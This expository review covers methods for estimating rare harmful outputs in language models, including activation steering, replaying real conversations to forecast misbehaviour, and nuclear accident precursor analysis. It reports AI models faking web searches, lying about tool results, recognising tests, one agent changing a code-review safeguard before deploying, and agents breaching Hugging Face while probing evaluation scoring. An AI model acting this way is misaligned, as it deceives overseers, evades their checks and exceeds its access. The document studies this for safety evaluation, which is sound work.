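Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the general problem for language models and tested the technique on random strings of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Each token was drawn independently from a set such as English words or Python code. The model always chose the next token with the highest score, and the rare event was that it chose a particular token.

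"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three models, with one, two and four layers, that were small enough to find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use only 65,536 runs. One version of importance sampling made each input token more or less common according to its own effect on the target's score. Another took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that together raise the score.

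Both versions of importance sampling estimate the probability as zero unless they sample at least one input that produces the target output. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a long password, they will probably never sample a query that contains it.

### Estimating from activations

Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need such an input and instead use the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Their main method records the activations just before the output for many random inputs and splits each set into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. The 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, but the split only guarantees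 that they are uncorrelated.

In this test, importance sampling was more accurate than the activation methods, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But many of the estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice, since they are what the method is meant to estimate.

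Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Wu and Hilton's measure penalizes underestimates more heavily, and the gap grows with the size of the error. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For estimates a thousand times too low and too high, the penalties are 992 and 5.9, respectively.

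They also introduce a new estimator based on *multilevel splitting*, which divides a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The procedure draws a set of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It copies and slightly varies these to refill the set, then repeats until enough of them produce the target. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each step.

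On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero without the fitted adjustment. Wu and Hilton's main activation method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The new estimator had less bias but a wider spread of errors. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the activation method did better because of its upward bias. A safety team might reasonably prefer that bias, although it could get the same protection more openly by adding a margin to a less biased estimate.

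Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest events. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Activation methods have another problem: a combination of activations that would produce the target may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on risk. No one has shown that these activation methods work on models as large as those that companies release.

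### Rare answers to a fixed query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to larger models and full answers. For a fixed query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the probability of any harmful answer rather than of one chosen sentence.

Angell and colleagues' altered copy is the same model with its activations shifted. To make the copy refuse less, they compare the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and partly remove the difference while the copy writes its answer. A strongly altered copy gives more harmful answers, but they are less like the original's, which makes the weights vary widely. The researchers therefore bring the copy closer to the original by mixing the two models' word probabilities or by having the copy write only the beginning of each answer.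 They choose the settings on a tenth of the queries and then use them for all the queries.

One study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, 74% of the requests had at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match the estimates from these 10,000 answers, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

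The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. Angell and colleagues left out queries whose 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer. A query with a true probability of one in 100,000 would have only a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stayed, its reference value would be at least ten times too high. They also report some estimates far below one in a million, which nobody has checked by direct sampling.

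Another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful, and its mistakes distort the estimate more as harm becomes rarer. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, the estimate will be about 11 times the true rate, however many samples there are.

Angell and colleagues then had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. The wording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most dangerous rewrite raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. With 100 answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most dangerous rewrites.

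Because results for one wording predict results for another so poorly, they also tried to forecast the risk from new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Forecasts from 30% of the rewrites were accurate for the other 70%. But the split was random, so almost every request had rewrites in both groups. The test therefore doesn't show how well the forecast would work for new kinds of request. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any τ above the highest probability among the test queries, so estimating the risk at higher values of τ requires a fitted tail like the one Jones and colleagues use.

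### Models behind an API

Shifting a model's activations requires access to its internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only prompts and responses. The method generates 200 random numbers, uses a second, open model to turn them into a 40-token prompt, and sends the prompt to the model under test. It then applies multilevel splitting to the random numbers, keeping those that led to the most extreme responses.

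The study covered responses of at least 20,000 tokens, which are expensive to produce, and responses that repeat themselves almost endlessly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the top tenth of responses were longer than 878 tokens, the top hundredth longer than 1,719 and the top thousandth longer than 8,118. About a third of the samples longer than 8,118 tokens reached 20,000, so the estimated probability was 0.001 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such response. For GPT-5.4 with its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

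In four cases where the behaviour was common enough to check by ordinary sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

The random prompts are very different from those in normal use. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them when Eshra and colleagues tested Claude. The estimates also depend heavily on which model turns the numbers into prompts. One Nvidia model produced overlong responses to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.9% of those built with a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

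### When the queries change after release

All these methods estimate risk for a particular distribution of queries, or for a single query. A developer who uses the result to forecast a released model's risk has to assume that users will send queries from the same distribution and that attackers won't adapt. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of queries but not in their kind. They hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones, but acknowledge that attackers may adjust to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

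If the assumption fails, the forecast can be wrong even when the line fits the test data perfectly. Suppose the line in the earlier example is exactly right, so that the top query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 1.7%. After release, someone publishes a collection of effective prompts, which makes each of the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 queries 100 times as common, so that together they are now 1 in 100. The top query in 100,000 then has the elicitation probability that the top query in 10 million used to have, which is 16% on the same line. No amount of test data could have revealed the error, because the data would have been the same whether or not anyone later published the prompts.

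Attackers can also repeat a query that only occasionally produces a harmful answer. If each answer is independent, the query with a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer has an 81% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. The aggregate-risk forecast doesn't account for this, because it treats each query as a separate draw from the population.

Release can change the queries a model receives, because it gives people a reason to search for prompts that trigger the harm and a chance to share them. A forecast based on a small trial before release may therefore be much lower than the counterfactual probability of harm.

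A developer who knew how the mix of queries would change could reweight the test results to match, as in the adjustment formula, provided that the test included every kind of query. Without that knowledge, the developer can still put a limit on how far the probability of harm could rise. If no query becomes more than k times as common, the probability of harm per query rises by at most a factor of k. With k at 1,000, an estimate of one in a billion would become at most one in a million. This is a good reason to estimate probabilities that seem too small to matter. Wu and Hilton give a similar reason, which is that rare inputs may become much more common. The limit is of little use against an attacker who can choose one harmful prompt and send only that, because k is then enormous.

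Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would help if users' behaviour changed gradually, but a newly published jailbreak could cause harm before the next update. Starting with more realistic queries would also help. OpenAI generates them by simulating deployment, although Eshra and colleagues note that the resulting estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

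## Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI gets realistic queries by reusing real ones. In *deployment simulation*, it takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes the last reply, and has an unreleased model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method and compare its forecasts with what happened after release. It has five steps:

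1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
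5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

### A counterfactual estimate

The developer decides which model writes the reply, and the new model gets the same conversation openings whether or not anyone ever releases it. If h is an opening, the method estimates

P(harm | do(new model)) = Σ P(harm | h, new model) × P(h), summed over the openings h

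This is the adjustment formula, with the opening in place of the common cause Z. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work by Léon Bottou and colleagues, a 2013 paper on computational advertising that treats changes to a deployed learning system as counterfactual interventions.

A developer can replay real conversations using a model that its screening has blocked, whereas no incident register covers such models. Triggers also appear in the replayed conversations about as often as they did in real use, unlike in constructed scenarios.

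Checking the forecast is harder because the fifth step requires releasing the model. All the accuracy figures below therefore come from models that OpenAI considered safe enough to release. Forecasts for models that it withheld might be less accurate, and nobody could check them without releasing those models.

The formula is also approximate because P(h) describes the old model's conversations, which may differ from the new model's, and because the replay covers only a single reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

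### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They later revised these forecasts to make the simulation more realistic, but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

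The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. *Calculator hacking* means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
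| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale across three releases, and a median error of a factor of 1.5. A forecast can achieve a high correlation without predicting any change, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that each rate would stay the same.

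Predicting changes is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score. Without those ties, the replay's lead shrinks to 9 against 7 out of 10. But the ties do show a weakness of the challenging prompts, which could not detect whether extremist content had become more or less common.

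The replay did not do better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is encouraging, although nobody can know before release which rates will change. The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking largely determined the result. The result is therefore weak evidence about rare harms.

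The worst forecast predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of only three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two, after GPT-5.4's release Williams and colleagues also replayed users' conversations with it, having GPT-5.4 write the replies again in the simulated environment. Any difference between those replies and the real ones comes from the simulated environment. When GPT-5.4 writes the replies for both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own, any difference between the two sets of replies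 comes from the change in conversations.

The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

If one factor is 2 and the other is 0.5, they cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck. For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed the difference.

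This is encouraging for the method, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.4 differed only modestly from GPT-5.2, and people used the two models in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Conversations can also change while the model stays the same. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. Using only the latest conversations might reduce the error, but OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

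### Whether models recognise the replay

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than the constructed scenarios in the AISI studies. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

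Models also volunteered such suspicions about as rarely in the replay as in real use. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, and the replay's rate was within a factor of 2.6 of that. In two groups of alignment tests, the rate was between 1.2% and 26.8%.

The results for newer models doing longer tasks are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% among the several models that originally did the tasks. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and unexpected changes to files prompt these suspicions in both real and simulated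 work.

Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live, then tried to deploy the code. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's is about 0.31 to 0.70, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Test recognition is a more plausible explanation. To check this, OpenAI left out tasks in which either model said it suspected a test, and Astra's advantage grew slightly, from 53% fewer flags to 57% fewer. This only partly answers the concern, because a model may suspect a test without saying so, as Mythos 5 often did in AISI's study.

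### Simulating tools

Coding agents may make hundreds of *tool calls* in a single task, to read files, run programs or contact other services. Letting an unreleased model use the real services could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Developers often can't reconstruct every service as it was during the original conversation.

Williams and colleagues had another AI model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, using a judge model that saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. With no extra help for the simulator, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator also had the following:

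- the original conversation, so that it could repeat real responses and real errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services.

The original conversation becomes less useful to the simulator when the new model acts very differently from the old one, so it helps least when the new model takes a new kind of harmful action. In the Astra replay, a different judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time.

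OpenAI already uses such replays before releasing models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 on replayed coding tasks, mostly in minor ways, and that severe cases occurred in 0.01% of tasks for both models. It describes the related replay of ChatGPT conversations as experimental and warns of "sometimes significant biases in our estimates".

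### Public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because they don't have OpenAI's conversation records, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations and three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time with WildChat, compared with 50% for guessing.

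Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat was a much worse predictor of misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. Errors for the six most relevant categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. If the second explanation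 is right, the agreement is not evidence that WildChat prompts can detect rare, serious harms. The grader was an OpenAI model, which might favour its own company's models. A second grader gave almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

An independent group could repeat these comparisons, but only a developer can check the forecasts against its own private traffic, and the published checks so far come from OpenAI's staff.

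### What a replay misses

Williams and colleagues state a detection limit of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 replies, for new kinds of misbehaviour. The limit applies to a post-release audit of about 700,000 real conversations, but a replay of the same size would have the same limit. They assume the audit will detect any new misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. At a rate of 1 in 35,000, the expected number of occurrences is 20, and the chance of at least ten is 99.5%. They chose 99.5% so that, with up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the chance of missing one or more would be at most 5%.

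The table applies the same standard to rarer misbehaviour.

| True rate | Expected in 700,000 replies | Chance of at least 10 | Occurrences in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35,000 | 20 | 99.5% | 28,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 17% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.7 | 4 in a billion | 1,000 |

The audit would almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in a million replies, yet that harm would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Even if one case were enough to reveal the harm, the audit would have only a 50% chance of finding one. Meeting the original standard for this harm would take 20 million conversations. With 200,000 conversations, the number that Williams and colleagues had from GPT-5.2, the detection limit rises to 1 in 10,000.

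The assumption that ten occurrences are enough is also doubtful. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is a single, fairly common example. OpenAI tested its separate monitor for coding agents by removing the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, though it rated 95% of them as at least moderate. Human reviewers mainly look at cases rated severe.

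Williams and colleagues suggest finding rarer harms by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. This requires some risky conversations to start with, but the sample leaves out many places where they might occur, including some that a person planning a crime might well prefer. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, traffic from other companies' software, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

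Old conversations can't include people whom the new model's abilities will attract, and more data would not solve this problem. Suppose that one conversation in 10 million with the old model is an attempt to plan a cyberattack, and that the new model would give useful help half the time. A perfect replay of unlimited size would forecast 50 harmful replies per billion conversations. If word of the new model's skill makes such attempts 100 times as common, the actual number will be 5,000 per billion.

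The replayed conversations may also understate demand among the old model's own users, because a user who was refused may have given up before writing the messages that would have tested the new model.

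## Accidents and near misses

Investigators can study a real accident without simulating users or inventing a scenario, because the trigger has already occurred. But serious accidents are rare, so industries that have few of them also study near misses, in which only part of the sequence leading to an accident occurred.

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor shut down without damage to its core. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, partly to find out how close other plants had come to a similar accident. Its analysts later estimated that the 1977 event had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in core damage.

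### Two measures of a near miss

A *precursor* is an event or fault that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. The NRC finds most of them in reports that plant owners must file by law when a safety function fails or a plant departs from the terms of its licence. The NRC keeps permanent inspectors at each plant, and the penalties for not reporting are severe. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute".

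The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the programme's two measures:

- The *conditional core damage probability* applies when an *initiating event*, such as a loss of outside power, has occurred. Analysts set the probability of that event to 1 and calculate how likely core damage was to follow.
- The *increase in core damage probability* applies when a plant finds faulty or unavailable equipment but no initiating event has occurred. Analysts calculate the probability of core damage over the whole time the fault lasted, then subtract the normal probability for the same period.

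Both calculations use an *event tree*, which starts with an initiating event and branches wherever a system or an operator could succeed or fail. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities along it. The total probability of core damage is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in it.

A hypothetical plant loses outside power once in 25 years. It has two emergency generators, each with a 5% chance of failing to start. If both fail, the crew has a 90% chance of restoring power in time to save the core. A loss of power therefore leads to core damage with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025. If one generator is already broken, the probability rises to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

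| What happened | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The plant lost power and one generator failed | 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.005 |
| One generator was broken for three months, but the plant never lost power | 0.01 × 0.005 − 0.01 × 0.00025 | 0.0000475 |

The 0.01 in the second row is the chance of losing power in three months. The generator is equally broken in both rows, but the first result is about a hundred times the second because the trigger occurred in the first row. In the notation used earlier, the first measure is P(H | T) for a plant with the fault. The second multiplies that probability by the probability of the trigger and subtracts a baseline, so it is a marginal risk.

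The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* classifies an event or fault as a precursor if its result is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor at one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. The hypothetical loss of power would be a significant precursor, and the broken generator would be an ordinary one.

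For initiating events, the threshold is sometimes higher than one in a million. To avoid counting every routine shutdown, the NRC also requires an event's conditional core damage probability to exceed that of a lasting loss of the systems that normally remove heat from the plant's reactor. A 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a conditional core damage probability of 6 in a million, but it didn't count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A faulty relief valve at the South Texas plant did count, although the NRC's preliminary figure for it was only 3 in a million.

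The method suits a field with few disasters because it estimates the probability of a rare chain of events from the probabilities of individual events that are much more common. Plants test their generators every month, so analysts can learn how often a generator fails to start without observing many meltdowns. According to Sattison, the first analysts calculated the failure probabilities in their event trees from failures plants had reported and estimates of how often the equipment had been tested or needed.

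### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire in the room below the control room. It burned for more than six hours and damaged the cables of all the emergency cooling equipment for the Unit 1 reactor. The NRC later published an event tree for the fire.

| Branch point | What happened |
|---|---|
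| Operators shut down the reactor | Succeeded |
| Electrical boards keep supplying the cooling systems | Failed |
| Main steam valves stay open, so heat can leave in the normal way | Failed (they closed automatically) |
| Operators open relief valves, so a substitute pump can supply water | Succeeded |
| Relief valves stay open | Failed (they closed, which cut off the pump's water) |
| Workers repair the valves and restore the pump's supply | Succeeded |
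| Operators establish normal shutdown cooling | Succeeded at 9:10 the next morning |

During the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the water in the reactor fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The core survived because the remaining safeguards worked. In 1982, the NRC put the conditional core damage probability, meaning the chance of core damage given the failures that had occurred, at 39%.

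Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, asks why the figure isn't zero, given that the core was not damaged. The answer is that the analysts don't condition on everything that happened. They treat the failures as certain, but give each success its usual chance of having gone the other way. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains why the successes at Browns Ferry were far from guaranteed. Workers made temporary power connections with cable from a warehouse that had no obligation to stock it. The pumps they used had less thorough testing than safety equipment, and the crew had little time to correct a mistake. If three improvised steps like these each had an 85% chance of working, all three would work 61% of the time, which leaves a 39% chance of core damage. (The 85% is an illustration, not the NRC's figure.)

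The 39% is therefore the probability of core damage given another fire that disables the same equipment. It would be far too high for cable fires in general, since most would presumably do less damage. It also does not account for how often such fires start.

The fire also showed a weakness of event trees. The plant had two separate sets of safety equipment so that one could fail without the other, but a single fire disabled parts of both. Multiplying probabilities along a path gives the wrong answer if the failures have a common cause. In the hypothetical plant, two generators that fail independently would both be out 0.25% of the time. If something such as a fire or flood also disables both 1% of the time, the chance of losing both is about 1.25%, five times as high. The NRC uses precursors to find connections like this that its models have missed.

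### A trigger that never came

The most recent significant precursor was also at Davis-Besse. In February 2002, the plant's owner found that three of the nozzles that carry control rods through the top of the reactor vessel were leaking through cracks. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) reports that one of them had begun to crack around its circumference, and that another came loose during repairs. The top of the vessel had also deteriorated.

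No initiating event occurred at Davis-Besse, so the NRC calculated the increase in core damage probability. The main possible trigger was a break in the vessel head that let cooling water escape. After such a break, pumps would have had to inject more water, then collect it from a sump at the bottom of the building and recirculate it. Other faults at the plant meant that debris could have clogged the sump and the injection pumps might have degraded while recirculating the water. The combined increase from all these faults was 0.006, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

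That total doesn't show how much of the danger came from the trigger and how much from the response. An increase of 0.006 could mean a 0.6% chance of a break that was certain to damage the core, or a 6% chance of a break that would have damaged it one time in ten. The event tree has to separate the probability of a break from the probability of core damage given a break, because stronger nozzles would reduce the first and a better sump would reduce the second.

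Davis-Besse also shows why the programme analyses faults together. Another NRC process assesses each of an owner's failings separately, so it can miss combinations. Suppose one generator at the hypothetical plant was broken for 30 days, and the other was out for maintenance during five of them. A loss of power would have led to core damage with probability 0.1 on those five days and 0.005 on the other 25, so the five days account for about 80% of the month's risk.

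### What the precursor record shows

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) covered 1969 to 1979. According to Sattison, this first study examined about 19,400 reports, identified 169 precursors, and estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 430 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about once in 6,250 reactor-years. The number of precursors per year had hardly changed, but they were less dangerous on average, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer connected failures.

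The number of precursors has since fallen. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 149 from 2008 to 2017. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Plant owners filed 165 event reports in 2024. The NRC analysed 24 of the events in detail and found nine precursors, and its inspectors found a tenth that no report had covered. None of the ten was a significant precursor. For fiscal 2025, the NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, which include significant precursors.

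The number of precursors is a poor guide to the total risk, because two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total. The count can also hide a problem with one kind of equipment. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, which equals the programme's record for any three years, although the NRC found no statistically significant trend.

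The NRC infers from the lack of a rising trend that its oversight works. Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall trends in risk from the earlier decades, because the selection rules and the models changed so much. In 1990, for example, analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events that they couldn't practically analyse. The number of reports that owners filed also fell, from 3,861 in 1981 to 370 in fiscal 2013, mainly, according to Lochbaum, because the NRC stopped requiring reports of minor events.

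The recent fall is harder to attribute to changing methods, because the NRC added earthquakes to its analyses of equipment faults in 2018 and high winds in 2020, and both additions should have increased the count. The omission of internal fires from most of its plant models is a more serious gap, since the 39% figure for Browns Ferry came from a fire. When a model omits a hazard, analysts estimate its effect from other studies, often without an exact figure.

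Lochbaum doubts the programme is worth the effort. He argues that plants have already identified the necessary repairs by the time the analyses are finished, and says he knows of none that changed what anyone did or when. His criticism of their speed fits Davis-Besse, where the final analysis appeared almost three years after the discovery. The NRC has since become faster, and finished some of its 2024 reviews within weeks. Even a slow analysis can correct the models the NRC uses to judge the next event, although that is a smaller benefit than preventing an accident.

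### Imagining a worse outcome

Gordon Woo, who models catastrophe risks at the company RMS, has proposed a more open-ended exercise called *downward counterfactual analysis*, in which the analyst asks how a past event could have turned out worse. After a loss, most people instead imagine how they could have avoided it, which psychologists call an upward counterfactual. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a report on the method with RMS in 2017.

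Suppose a hurricane passes 100 kilometres from a large city and costs insurers $1 billion. Two days earlier, forecasters had given it a 10% chance of hitting the city directly, which would have cost $40 billion. An insurer that sets its prices from past losses would record $1 billion, but weighting both outcomes by their forecast probabilities gives an expected loss of almost $5 billion.

| Outcomes included | Expected loss |
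|---|---|
| Only what happened | $1 billion |
| A 10% chance of a direct hit | $4.9 billion |
| The same, with a 10% chance that a direct hit also breaks the flood barrier and costs $200 billion | $6.5 billion |
| The same, with a 30% chance that a direct hit breaks the barrier | $9.7 billion |

The second row is well supported because forecasters have checked their predictions against the paths of many storms. The last two rows depend on how likely the barrier is to break in a storm it has never faced. If nobody knows whether that chance is 10% or 30%, imagining the failure gives good reason to inspect the barrier but no basis for choosing between $6.5 billion and $9.7 billion.

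Analysts also choose which variants to imagine. One who doesn't consider the barrier failing will find less risk than one who does, even if both calculate correctly. Lochbaum gives the extreme case in which analysts could combine any event with a ruptured reactor vessel, so that a burned-out light bulb in a nuclear plant's office would count as a precursor.

The NRC's programme is a stricter form of the same exercise. It limits the variants to failures in a standard event tree and takes most of their probabilities from equipment records. Two analysts are therefore more likely to agree, but both may miss a danger that the tree leaves out. An analyst using Woo's method may think of that danger, but because the search starts from past events, it is least likely to find harms unlike any in the record.

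### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers now have their own near misses. In the most serious, in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) breached Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The trigger was an evaluation that gave the agents a hacking task and failed to keep them isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

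The agents' goal was one reason this incident did not cause greater harm. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. If they had set out to tamper with the files that Hugging Face distributes, and had obtained enough access to do it, the damage could have spread to the developers who download them. Nobody has a sound basis for assigning a probability to this downward counterfactual.

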